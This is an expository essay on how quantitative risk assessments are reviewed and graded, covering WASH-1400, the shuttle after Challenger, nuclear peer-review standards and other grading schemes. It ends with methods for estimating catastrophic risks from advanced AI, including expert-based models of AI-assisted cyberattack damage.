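WASH-1400 took three years to complete. After a long controversy over its calculations and summary, the NRC set up an outside review group in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics and past defenders of the study. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), concluded that the method was sound but that the error ranges were "greatly understated". The group could not tell whether the study's estimate of the chance of a core melt was too high or too low.

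The calculation they criticised most harshly concerned shared failures. Control rods shut down the nuclear reaction, and the analysts wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. They put the probability for a single rod at 10⁻⁴. If the rods failed independently, the answer would be 10⁻¹². If one rod failure in a hundred took the other two with it, the answer would be 10⁻⁶. The analysts treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took the square root of their product:

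$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound is absurd for the same reason as the figure for the twelve bolts, and it pulls the answer down. The ordinary average of the two bounds is 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times the analysts' answer. They had no engineering reason to prefer one average to the other.

The estimate for the shutdown system as a whole seems to have suffered less. During a test in Germany, the shutdown system of an American-designed reactor turned out not to work. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a failed system goes unnoticed for about two weeks, so the probability that it is out of action when needed is roughly

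$$\frac{1}{659} \times \frac{2}{52} \approx 6 \times 10^{-5}$$

This is four to five times the figure in WASH-1400. One failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that an indefensible step in a calculation doesn't always make the result wildly wrong.

In another case, the analysts used a formula where they could have looked for the cause. During the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, the last four relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because the compressed-air tank they shared had run out. To estimate how likely an earlier failure had been, the analysts assumed that the valves fail at random, after five and a half hours on average, and got 63%. Lewis and colleagues compare this to a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank. The same formula would give it about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

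The analysts had defended fault trees with 50 comparisons in which the observed failure rate was within a factor of four of the predicted one. Lewis and colleagues point out that these successes involved simple equipment such as meters and switches, where the known failure rate of one component determines the result. The comparisons therefore tested the failure-rate data far more than the fault trees.

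WASH-1400 also covered only two reactors in detail. The analysts applied the results to 98 others without widening the error range. But many of those reactors lacked an automatic pump trip that made one type of core melt ten times less likely in the calculation. Other choices exaggerated the risk. For example, the analysts gave operators little credit for improvising, although improvising saved the reactor at Browns Ferry.

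The study had already been peer reviewed, but Lewis and colleagues considered the review inadequate. The reviewers had little time, and many of the people competent to do the work worked for the reactor industry. Reviewers also struggled to follow a calculation through the main report and its eleven appendices. One reviewer reported that 34 of the 45 deficiencies his company had found in the draft remained in the final version. In reply to concerns about groundwater, the analysts had written that radioactive strontium in a river would stay well below the permitted level. Lewis and colleagues repeated the calculation with the study's own numbers and got ten times the permitted level.

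Their own review also had a gap, because none of the seven reviewers was an expert on human error, which they thought was one of the main difficulties in estimating the risk. They relied on advice from others.

### What the regulator did next

In January 1979, the NRC's chairman (Hendrie, 1979) sent Congress a statement in which the commissioners accepted the findings, withdrew their endorsement of the study's summary, and said they did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable. When the study came out in 1975, the NRC had announced that nuclear plants were "about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents" than other human activities.

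The commissioners still wanted their staff to use QRA more widely. The staff were allowed to use the probabilities in WASH-1400 to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a decision. They could estimate the absolute failure probability of a subsystem only if they had enough data. They had to include the Lewis report with every copy of WASH-1400 they sent out. These rules are close to what Rae and colleagues later advised for a Level Two assessment, whose parts can be useful even though its total risk figure is not.

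Lewis and colleagues had also complained that the NRC was neglecting the study's warning about small leaks and human error. Ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, the commissioners told their staff to use risk assessment in setting priorities for research and inspection.

### The shuttle after Challenger

After the loss of Challenger, a presidential commission called for an independent audit of NASA's efforts to reassess the shuttle's risks. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) came from 14 months' work by a committee led by Alton Slay, a retired Air Force general. John Garrick, who had helped define risk as the answer to three questions, was a member for the first five months.

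The committee described NASA's methods as "largely qualitative". The methods centred on failure mode and effects analysis, and any item whose failure could cause the loss of the crew, the vehicle or the mission went on the critical items list. NASA's policy was not to fly with such items, so its managers had to grant a waiver for each one. They based these decisions mainly on a written rationale for keeping the item. The committee thought these rationales served to justify the existing design, and it saw little emphasis on creative ways to eliminate the failures.

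The analysis includes no probabilities, so managers can't use it to tell which of many waivers matters most. It also traces each failure only within the subsystem where it occurs. The committee recommended a single, integrated programme for assessing and managing risk, and its report has a section on the need for quantitative measures.

The shuttle is therefore an odd test case for a model of QRA. Rae and colleagues recorded 20 flaws in the shuttle case, including the omission of software failures and conclusions that should have been numerical. Five of the 20, including these two, appear in none of the other reviews. Rae and colleagues say that many of the flaws they list apply equally to assessments without numbers. The shuttle review supports this, but it is weaker evidence about what goes wrong in quantitative work.

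### Which flaws recurred

The two most common flaws, each appearing in six of the nine reviews, were ignoring the chance that the methods or models are unreliable and making no provision for checking the conclusions and assumptions against evidence. Describing the uncertainty in the data poorly and not considering rival models each appeared in five. All four are Level Three flaws, and three of them concern uncertainty. No flaw at any other level appeared in more than four reviews.

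On average, a Level One flaw appeared in 1.7 reviews, a Level Two flaw in 2.6, a Level Three flaw in 2.7 and a Level Four flaw in 2.9. Basic failures of documentation may be less common in assessments important enough to get a published review than in, for example, a consultant's report for a private client.

These figures count the flaws reviewers reported, which may differ from the flaws the assessments had. Rae and colleagues say there is limited evidence on how well expert review finds flaws. Of the nine groups of reviewers, only Lewis's reported that dependencies were treated wrongly, a mistake Rae and colleagues often see in their own work. This is probably because six of the nine groups reviewed assessments of pollution, food or pesticides, where analysts use fault trees less and so have fewer chances to make this mistake.

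Rae and colleagues don't grade the nine assessments, but their rule would put seven at Level One and the other two, on radon and the pesticide, at Level Two. With so many at the lowest level, a regulator can learn little from the scale about which assessment to trust more.

### Is the list complete and realistic?

The list was almost certain to pass the test of completeness, because Rae and colleagues had extended it to cover every error they found in the nine reviews. They acknowledge that it may omit errors that peer reviewers rarely or never detect.

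A fairer test would be to fix the list of flaws and then apply it to new reviews. The existing results give a rough idea of what might happen. Twenty flaws appear in exactly one review, an average of about 2.2 for each of the nine reviews. If the list had been based on the reviews alone, a tenth review would probably have added about two more flaws. Some of these would already be on the actual list, because Rae and colleagues also drew on the literature and their own experience.

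The nine reviews may also fit the list less well than the results suggest. For WASH-1400, Rae and colleagues recorded the flaw "Peer review has not been conducted", but according to the NRC's press release, people had sent in more than 1,800 pages of comments. The Lewis report criticized the analysts for evading valid comments, which is not one of the flaws on the list.

Rae and colleagues also recorded no Level Four flaws for WASH-1400, although the full Lewis report has several pages on questions that divided the experts. One was whether radiation adds a fixed number of cancers or multiplies the existing rate. If it multiplies the rate for all cancers, the predicted number could be four times higher. Rae and colleagues cite a five-page journal version of the report, which may explain why they missed these disagreements.

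Realism has better support. Of the 78 flaws, 76 appear in at least one review. The other two are misapplying the criteria for accepting a risk and answering the wrong question, and Rae and colleagues have seen both in their own work. Two or more reviews report 56 of the flaws.

However, a flaw counts as realistic here if a reviewer reported it, and reviewers can be wrong. Lewis and colleagues complained that in reactor safety, a peer comment had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". Comments from recognised experts are more reliable than that, but Rae and colleagues did not check whether each criticism in the nine reviews was correct.

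### Is the order right?

The main argument for the order of the levels is that low-level flaws hide higher-level ones. Reviewers who don't know an assessment's scope or method can't sensibly judge whether the analysts chose the right data. The published reviews don't fit a strict version of this argument, under which reviewers who found Level One flaws would have found little else. Every group reported flaws at three or more levels, and three groups reported flaws at all four. The two groups that reported no Level One flaws also reported the fewest flaws overall.

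Rae and colleagues reply that most of these cases come from combining reviewers with different views. In the gluten review, one expert found mainly Level One flaws and another mainly Level Four flaws. Rae and colleagues think that correcting the flaws the first expert found would probably make the second expert's comments irrelevant. They accept that reviewers often notice flaws at several levels, but say that resolving the higher ones requires fixing the lower ones first.

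This reply works for the gluten review but not for the reviews of WASH-1400 or the shuttle, where a committee wrote one joint report. Lewis and colleagues found WASH-1400 extremely hard to follow but still identified exactly what was wrong with the control rod calculation. An engineer could have replaced that calculation without first making the rest of the report readable.

The Level One grade, meant for assessments that nobody can safely use as they stand, also fits badly with the reviewers' conclusions. Lewis and colleagues called WASH-1400 the most complete single picture of reactor accident probabilities then available, and the NRC kept using parts of it. The mismatch arises because the model puts assessments with a confusing account of their method at the same level as those with no account at all, although a confusing account is a much smaller obstacle.

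### Agreement between graders, and accuracy

A grade is of little use to a regulator if it depends on who assigns it. Rae matched the criticisms in all nine reviews to the list, and Alexander independently did the same for some of them, but they published no figure for how often they agreed. A simple percentage would have needed careful reading. With 78 flaws and nine reviews, there were 702 possible entries, and they marked 195 of them, or 28%. Two people marking entries at random at that rate would still agree about 60% of the time:

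$$0.28^2 + 0.72^2 \approx 0.60$$

Reviewers who mostly agree on the flaws could still give different grades, because the grade depends on the flaw at the lowest level. A single Level One flaw would move the radon assessment down a level. Real grading is also harder than this exercise, because here other people had already found the flaws.

The Electric Power Research Institute, which works for the American power industry, had also reviewed WASH-1400, so its findings can be compared with those of Lewis and colleagues. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* reports that the two reviews generally agreed, except on how the study treated accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down and on whether its numbers were too high or too low. Lewis and colleagues could not say which, whereas the comparison concludes that any underestimate of the risk was by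 a factor of less than four, and that an overestimate was more likely. Two groups can therefore find much the same flaws and disagree about their effect on the result. The groups were not entirely independent, since one of the Lewis committee's seven members came from the institute.

Rae and colleagues did not test whether assessments with higher grades are more accurate. Software engineers can compare defects in programs written by organisations at different levels of maturity, because software failures are frequent enough to count. Assessments of rare accidents can't be scored this way, but parts of them can. In the simulator studies of reactor crews, for example, graders could have rated each team's analysis before the crews began, and researchers could then have compared the grades with the errors in the analyses. Higher grades might not have predicted smaller errors, since more detailed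 analyses were not reliably more accurate.

Another test could use the benchmark exercises. Graders could rate each team's assessment of the same ammonia store without seeing the other teams' results, and researchers could then check whether the highly graded estimates were closer together. This would show whether the grade is linked to reliability, but not whether it is linked to accuracy. As an easier first step, Rae and colleagues propose checking which of the flaws existing standards already guard against.

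## Graded review in nuclear regulation and other fields

American reactor owners began grading one another's risk assessments in the late 1990s, long before Rae and colleagues proposed their maturity model. They wanted to use the assessments to justify changes at their plants, such as testing some valves less often, and hoped a recognised review would mean the NRC did not have to examine every assessment in depth.

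### The industry's grades from 1 to 4

The owners of boiling water reactors devised the first scheme and tried it at three plants. Owners of other designs adapted it, and their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), published the common version as NEI 00-02. NEI's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Peer Review Process Guidance* (2006) describes how it worked. A team of experienced analysts read the owner's documents, then spent a week at the plant. They worked through checklists for eleven parts of the assessment, including the arrangements for keeping it up to date, and gave each part a grade that showed what the owner could use that part for.

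| Grade | What the graded part could support |
|---|---|
| 1 | Looking for the plant's weak points |
| 2 | Ranking equipment by its importance to risk |
| 3 | Regulatory decisions, together with conventional engineering analysis |
| 4 | Regulatory decisions, as their main basis |

The order of the grades fits the evidence on QRA fairly well, since higher grades support uses that depend more on accurate numbers. Each part had its own grade, so an owner with a 4 for failure data and a 2 for human reliability knew where to spend money.

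Reviewers also ranked each problem from A, which the owner had to fix to make the assessment adequate, to D, which was an editorial slip. They based the rank on the problem's importance at that plant. In the 2014 model, by contrast, each type of flaw has a fixed level, regardless of how much damage it does.

Reviewers from the same industry may share its blind spots. In October 2000, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety considered NEI 00-02 at the same meeting as *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade*. In that report, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organisation, objected that the plants' risk studies assumed plants always meet their safety requirements and don't deteriorate with age. Visiting reviewers who made the same assumptions in their own plants' studies would be unlikely to question them.

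### The standard and its capability categories

A formal standard gradually replaced the checklists. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued the first edition in 2002, and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) published companion standards on external hazards and fires. The two societies combined them in 2008. The current edition is ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). "Level 1" means that the analysis follows accidents as far as core damage, and is not a quality grade. The standard covers equipment failures, human errors, fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds while the reactor is running, but ANS (2024) notes that it excludes sabotage and terrorism.

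The standard sets a few general objectives for each part of an assessment and divides them into detailed requirements. Until 2022, many of these came in up to three versions, called capability categories. A higher category demanded more detail, more use of the plant's own data or more realism. In the 2009 edition, for example, the requirement for estimating failure rates was roughly this:

| Category | What the analysts had to do |
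|---|---|
| I | Use industry-wide data, except for equipment unique to the plant |
| II | Combine industry data with the plant's own for every component that matters to the result |
| III | Do the same for every component |

The pumps at the imaginary chemical plant show the difference. Industry records give a failure probability of 0.003 per attempt, and a Category I analysis could stop there. Suppose, however, that the plant's own pumps have failed 6 times in 500 attempts, or 0.012. The industry figure describes other people's pumps, but six failures could be partly bad luck. A Category II analysis therefore combines the two sources. Because pumps vary from plant to plant, the analysts might give the industry record the weight of only 500 attempts, in which 1.5 failures would be expected:

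$$\frac{1.5 + 6}{500 + 500} = 0.0075$$

With this figure, and the same share of common-cause failures as before, the calculated frequency of a burst vessel rises from 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or from once in about 150,000 years to once in about 60,000.

Category III would require the same work for a minor valve that contributes 0.1% of the accident frequency. Even if the plant's records showed that the valve failed twice as often as the industry average, the total accident frequency would rise by only 0.1%. ASME/ANS removed Category III from the whole standard in 2022, largely for this reason. Category II already requires refined analysis of whatever matters most to the risk, and the committee saw no need to add more to a set of minimum requirements.

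The weakness of this argument is that analysts use the assessment itself to decide which components matter. If they set a component's failure rate far too low, the component may look unimportant and not be studied closely. The usual test partly guards against this, because a component also counts as important if the calculated risk would more than double if it were certain to fail. This can identify components whose failure rates were badly underestimated, but not failures missing from the model.

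### From peer review to a decision

The NRC links the standard to its decisions through Regulatory Guide 1.200, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020). The guide describes one way for an owner to show that an assessment is good enough for a particular purpose. It endorses the 2009 edition of the standard, with some exceptions, so owners who follow the guide still work with three categories, although the current edition has only two.

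Suppose an owner wants permission to keep a backup diesel generator out of service for 14 days instead of 3 during repairs. The owner works out which parts of the assessment the request depends on, such as the estimates of how often the plant loses grid power and how likely the other generators are to fail. Only those parts have to be good enough to support the request. NRC staff expect Category II to be sufficient for most requests and Category I for some requirements.

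Some decisions require more than ordinary good practice. Analysts don't usually include pipe failures in their basic model, but an owner who wants to change how the plant inspects its pipes has to include them. The 2014 model has no equivalent rule. A reviewer could find an assessment free of Level Two and Level Three flaws for its stated purpose, and somebody could then use it for a decision that depends on what it leaves out.

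The next step is peer review. Reviewers should not judge their own work, or work that they or their immediate supervisor supervised. They need experience in both doing and reviewing the kind of analysis they are assessing. When the plant's layout matters, as it does for fires and floods, they walk through the plant to check that the model matches it. They also compare the results with those for similar plants.

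Reviewers treat a requirement as met if the analysts satisfied it in most places and the exceptions look like isolated mistakes, but not if the analysts systematically neglected it. In both cases, the owner has to correct the exceptions or show that they don't affect the request, and record what was done. Unlike the 2014 model's rule, this lets reviewers have a missing version number added without rejecting the whole study.

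Reviewers write up serious problems as findings. The owner can fix the problem and have an independent team confirm that the finding is closed, or leave the finding open and show that it makes no difference to the decision. A finding about flooding in a distant building might not affect the request about the generator, but a finding that all the generators draw on one fuel tank would. The rule is stricter for newly developed methods. Owners can't use one in a request while any finding about it is open, unless they submit the method to the NRC.

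NRC staff can then concentrate on the main assumptions and the reviewers' concerns. They base their decision on conventional engineering analysis as well as the assessment's result. If the assessment leaves out a hazard, the owner can calculate an upper limit for its effect, add other precautions or restrict the change to what the model covers.

The system also deals with assessments that go out of date. A major change to the model, such as a new method, triggers a review of the changed part. Owners with the newer combined construction and operating licences must also upgrade their assessments every four years.

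This arrangement saves the regulator a lot of work, but it depends heavily on the peer reviewers. A flaw they miss is less likely to be found later, because the system is meant partly to avoid a second full review. NRC staff can audit how owners close findings, but this helps more with known problems than with undiscovered ones.

The NRC is extending this approach to other reactors and methods. In August 2026 it revised *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities*, its trial guide for reactor designs that aren't cooled by ordinary water. The same month it published draft guidance for its staff, *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications*, on reviewing probabilistic assessments and other systematic ways of evaluating risk.

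### What the nuclear reviews found

K. N. Fleming, a consultant who had taken part in peer reviews, described the recurring problems with these assessments in *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, a 2003 report for the NRC's advisory committee. Owners calculated figures meant to cover all hazards from assessments that covered only some. Analysts left things out even within the stated scope, built models that didn't match the plant, and treated uncertainty poorly or not at all. They also had no good way to represent ageing equipment or several reactors on one site.

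Comparing Fleming's list with the 78 flaws in the 2014 model is a small test of whether the model is complete. Most of the problems on Fleming's list, including the neglect of ageing, closely match one of the flaws. Poor treatment of uncertainty was also prominent in the nine reviews that Rae and colleagues studied. None of the flaws specifically covers several reactors sharing a site, which mattered at Fukushima, although a reviewer could probably fit that problem under a more general flaw.

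The report also examined a failure at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. In 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The acid had escaped through cracks in nozzles made of a metal called Alloy 600. Engineers had already evaluated this kind of cracking, both with and without probabilities, but Fleming found that neither kind of evaluation had accounted enough for epistemic uncertainty. A more complete evaluation would have considered other ways for the damage to progress and asked whether visual inspections could catch unexpected damage. Moving from Category I to Category II data on nozzle cracks would not have solved this problem, because the engineers misunderstood what a crack could lead to.

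Fleming interviewed NRC staff and industry representatives, who widely agreed that using risk assessment in regulation had improved safety and reduced unnecessary work. This is practitioners' opinion, like most of the evidence that QRA is useful. Fleming also recommended a programme to validate the assessments' results, which suggests that several years of peer review had not established whether they were right.

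Nobody seems to have measured how much peer review changes the risk estimates. The fall in calculated core damage frequencies since the 1990s doesn't isolate the effect of review, because the plants changed too. Correcting a flaw can also raise or lower an estimate, so a lower figure after review is not evidence of a better one. Evidence that reviewed assessments predict better is equally hard to find. The industry designed its review for every type of American reactor, so there is no obvious group of unreviewed plants for comparison.

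Researchers could still use the old grades to partly test whether higher grades go with more accurate predictions. They could take plants that got different grades for failure data or systems analysis in the early reviews and compare the predictions for each plant with how often its pumps and safety systems failed over the next twenty years. If the predictions for plants graded 4 were no more accurate than those for plants graded 2, the grades would be measuring something other than accuracy.

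### Grading a simulation

Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, relies on computer simulations for some conditions that engineers can't fully test. William Oberkampf, Martin Pilch and Timothy Trucano published a way to grade such simulations in 2007, the *Predictive Capability Maturity Model*. Assessors give a score from 0 to 3 for each of six elements:

- how faithfully the simulation represents the object's shape
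- how well it represents the physics and materials
- whether the software is free of errors
- whether the numerical solution is accurate enough
- how well the predictions agree with experiments
- how thoroughly the engineers analysed the uncertainties

At a score of 0, engineers rely mostly on judgement, which may be enough for a first look at a design. At a score of 3, they have assessed the element formally and independent experts have reviewed it, which is necessary when a high-stakes decision depends mainly on the simulation. A project team can set the score it needs for each element and compare it with the current score.

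Managers often ask for one overall score, but Oberkampf and colleagues advise reporting the lowest, average and highest scores. If a fire simulation scores 2, 2, 1, 1, 3 and 0, the summary is (0, 1.5, 3). The 2014 model's rule would keep only the 0, which would reveal a serious weakness but hide the good work on the other elements. The average is the least useful of the three numbers because the scores, like the 2014 model's levels, are only ordinal.

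The scheme's main advantage over the 2014 model is the element that compares predictions with experiments. A high score on that element requires measurements in conditions close to those of the intended use. A QRA team could meet this standard for a model of how ammonia spreads, but not for an estimate of how often a disaster that has never happened will occur.

### Grading a single number

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation called NUSAP in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990) to show people who use numbers in public policy how good each number is. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Any measurement with an error range includes the first three. The assessment is a judgement of how reliable the number is, and the pedigree records how it was produced.

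Experts usually score pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria. The table applies four common criteria to two figures from earlier sections, with scores chosen for illustration.

| Criterion | Pump fails to start: 0.003 | Bolt failures with a shared cause: 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Does it measure the right thing? | 3 (similar pumps elsewhere) | 1 (a percentage suggested by pump data) |
| Empirical basis | 4 (over 15,000 recorded attempts) | 1 (an educated guess) |
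| Quality of method | 4 (standard statistics) | 1 (no established method) |
| Checked against independent data | 3 (later records for similar equipment) | 0 (no check) |
| Total out of 16 | 14 | 3 |

The two figures would look equally trustworthy in a fault tree. Analysts can also compare each number's pedigree with its influence on the result. The bolt percentage is a priority for research because its pedigree is weak and it almost entirely determines the result. An equally poor guess that hardly affects the total can be left alone. This addresses a problem with the 2014 model, which is that the same kind of flaw can be harmless in one assessment and disastrous in another.

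But pedigree scores apply only to numbers in the assessment, so before 2011 a tsunami missing from the model would have had no score.

### Grading an organisation

In large construction projects, "quantitative risk analysis" usually means estimating how far a project may run over budget or past its completion date. AACE International, a professional association of cost engineers, publishes a maturity model for this work, *Recommended Practice 122R-22*. It grades an organisation's ability to quantify its project risks but does not prescribe a method. To reach a high level, the organisation must understand what it needs from the analysis and apply a method that suits those needs.

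*Maturity of Quantitative Risk Analysis undertaken for Capital Projects* (Chapman, 2015) describes a similar scheme in more detail. The scheme has five levels, adapted from the software industry's, and seven criteria: structure, leadership, strategy, process, people, systems and culture. Chapman plots the criteria separately so that managers can see, for example, when an organisation's process and people have improved but its culture has stayed the same.

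The scheme is a poor guide to any single report, because a capable company can still produce a bad analysis. Chapman partly makes up for this by listing things to check in each report, such as whether the analysts assumed that risks were independent or counted the same risk twice. Chapman also recommends modelling very unlikely, very damaging events separately because they can distort the total. That advice would not suit safety assessments, where those events are usually the main subject.

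Project analysts have the advantage that projects finish, so they can compare their forecasts with actual costs. Suppose a company sets each budget so that it has an 80% chance of being enough. Out of 50 projects, about 10 should go over budget. If the estimates were right and the projects independent, the chance of 25 or more going over would be about 2 in a million. Researchers could use such comparisons to test whether organisations at higher maturity levels make better forecasts. Chapman states that the reliability of the results largely depends on the maturity of the organisation's practices, but does not make this comparison.

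### How the designs differ

| Scheme | What gets a grade | What earns a higher grade | Link to a particular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity model of Rae and colleagues | A whole assessment | Absence of listed flaws | General advice for each level |
| NEI 00-02 (NEI) | Each of eleven parts | Meeting the checklist criteria | Each grade stands for a use |
| Nuclear standard (ASME/ANS) | Each detailed requirement | More detail, plant data and realism | Set by the NRC's guide for each request |
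| Sandia model | Each of six elements of a simulation | Stronger evidence and more formal review | Required score set by the project |
| NUSAP pedigree | Each number | Better origins and checks | Influence on the result in question |
| Project risk model (AACE International) | An organisation | Greater capability | The organisation's own needs |

Grading the parts separately answers the objection that one small fault can determine the grade of a whole assessment. It also gives readers more information. For example, separate grades could have shown that WASH-1400 was weak on shared failures and strong elsewhere. But somebody has to combine the grades, and an assessment's owner could point to ten good ones even if the eleventh undermines the total. The NRC addresses this by looking at the parts the decision depends on.

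A list of required features and a list of flaws overlap considerably, since a missing feature is a flaw. But the list of features is more helpful to analysts starting work, because it describes what to do. A list of flaws can include warning signs that are hard to turn into requirements, such as a result that exactly meets its target. Rae and colleagues think most of the nuclear standard's requirements could apply in other industries, so a reviewer elsewhere could reasonably use both lists.

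All of these schemes require judgement. Under the nuclear rule about "isolated" mistakes, for example, two reviewers could disagree about whether five omissions are isolated or systematic. Under NEI 00-02, the team discussed such questions until it reached a consensus, which gives the owner a clear answer but hides how much the reviewers disagreed. Some users of NUSAP instead show the range of experts' scores, which would be useful in the other schemes too.

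These graded reviews also share the 2014 model's most serious limitation, which is that nobody has shown that a better grade means a more accurate estimate of how often a rare disaster, such as a core melt or a burst vessel, will happen. Even the best grade only describes the process used to produce the estimate.

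## How catastrophic risks from AI are estimated

People who estimate catastrophic risks from advanced AI have even less evidence to work with than reactor analysts. The disasters they worry about, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with an AI system's help or the loss of human control over such a system, have not happened. Unlike a reactor with its pumps and valves, an AI model has no parts with known failure rates. Its developers train it on data instead of designing its parts, and they can't fully explain how it reaches its answers. In many scenarios, the harm also depends on criminals or governments who choose their targets and change their tactics.

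Most leading developers have measured capabilities instead of risk. They test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice break into a computer network, and promise stronger safeguards if the model reaches a set level of capability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that a test score is an input to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself. The harm also depends on who uses the model, against whom, and how well the victims are protected.

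### What the law requires

In the European Union, companies that supply the most capable general-purpose AI models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice that supports the AI Act. Signatories must model and estimate "systemic" risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them.

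California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law requires them to define thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their models against those thresholds, and publish the assessments and their plans for reducing the risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers can largely choose their own assessment method, so they can express the risk in very different ways.

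### Estimates in bands

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) offer a workbook that covers as many kinds of risk as possible. They would rather get "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its connections to the outside world (such as internet access) and the parts of society it could harm. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level, with the others held fixed, and ask what could go wrong. They consider harm from the system's skill at dangerous tasks as well as from its failures at important ones.

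The assessors then trace each scenario step by step from the AI system to the harm. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a system has some dangerous capability, a 4% chance that somebody misuses it if so, and a 1% chance that the misuse kills about 50,000 people:

$$0.5 \times 0.04 \times 0.01 = 0.0002$$

That is 1 in 5,000 over the period of the assessment. The assessors place this figure in a likelihood band rather than reporting it as precise. Most bands span a factor of ten. They also place the number of deaths in one of six severity bands. A table converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Four of its nine rows are below.

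| Likelihood | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The example is at level 5. California's threshold of 50 deaths falls in the second severity band, so the law covers events far smaller than the worst ones in the table.

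Bands suit estimates that are accurate to within a factor of ten at best, but they group together risks with very different expected death tolls. Level 6 includes both a 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths, an average of 5 deaths, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 3.5 million deaths, an average of 350. There is also no band between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. This gap may not matter much, because probably nobody could justify a figure that low for an AI system, given Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed analyses.

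A more serious problem is that the workbook's overall result is the highest level of any single scenario, whereas reactor analysts add up their accident sequences. A system with a thousand scenarios at that level therefore gets the same result as a system with one. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, they also keep the highest estimate. This guards against complacency, but a larger team will tend to report a higher risk simply because it has more members.

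Wisakanto and colleagues accept that different assessors may reach different risk levels. They require a written record of the evidence, assumptions and doubts behind each estimate, so that others can challenge it. The workbook was still in early user testing when they described it. Assessors choose its "Assessment Maturity Levels" in advance to set the study's breadth and depth, so these levels have little in common with those in Rae and colleagues' model.

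### Cyberattacks, step by step

Cyberattacks allow more detailed estimates, because they already happen and cost money every year. The team behind the methodology paper, most of it from the research organisation SaferAI, applied its method to nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected damage per year by multiplying four factors:

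$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

In an invented example, 20 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $8 million a year. Now suppose AI increases the number of gangs by 50%, the attempts per gang by 20%, the chance of success by 50% and the damage per success by 25%. Although no single factor doubles, the expected damage rises to $27 million a year, more than three times the original.

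To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, the team divides it into steps, such as getting into the network, running malicious code and moving from one machine to another. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every step does. Experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one succeeded, which avoids the crudest false assumption of independence, that one step's success has no bearing on the next.

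The team first estimates each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI, using reports of past attacks. To estimate how much an AI system of a given ability would change these figures, the team measures ability with two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which the team ranks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The experts read a description of the hardest task an imagined AI system can solve, then estimate each factor for attackers who use that system.

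Getting these estimates from experts takes a lot of work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to assess one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. With ten factors and five levels of ability, each expert had to give about 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The team weighted all the experts equally, whereas Cooke's method would have weighted them by how well they answered test questions.

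A computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, it picks one expert, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. After many runs, the spread of the results reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

### What the cyberattack models found

The expected damage was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was much higher still with an imagined system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the results for "current" AI are out of date.

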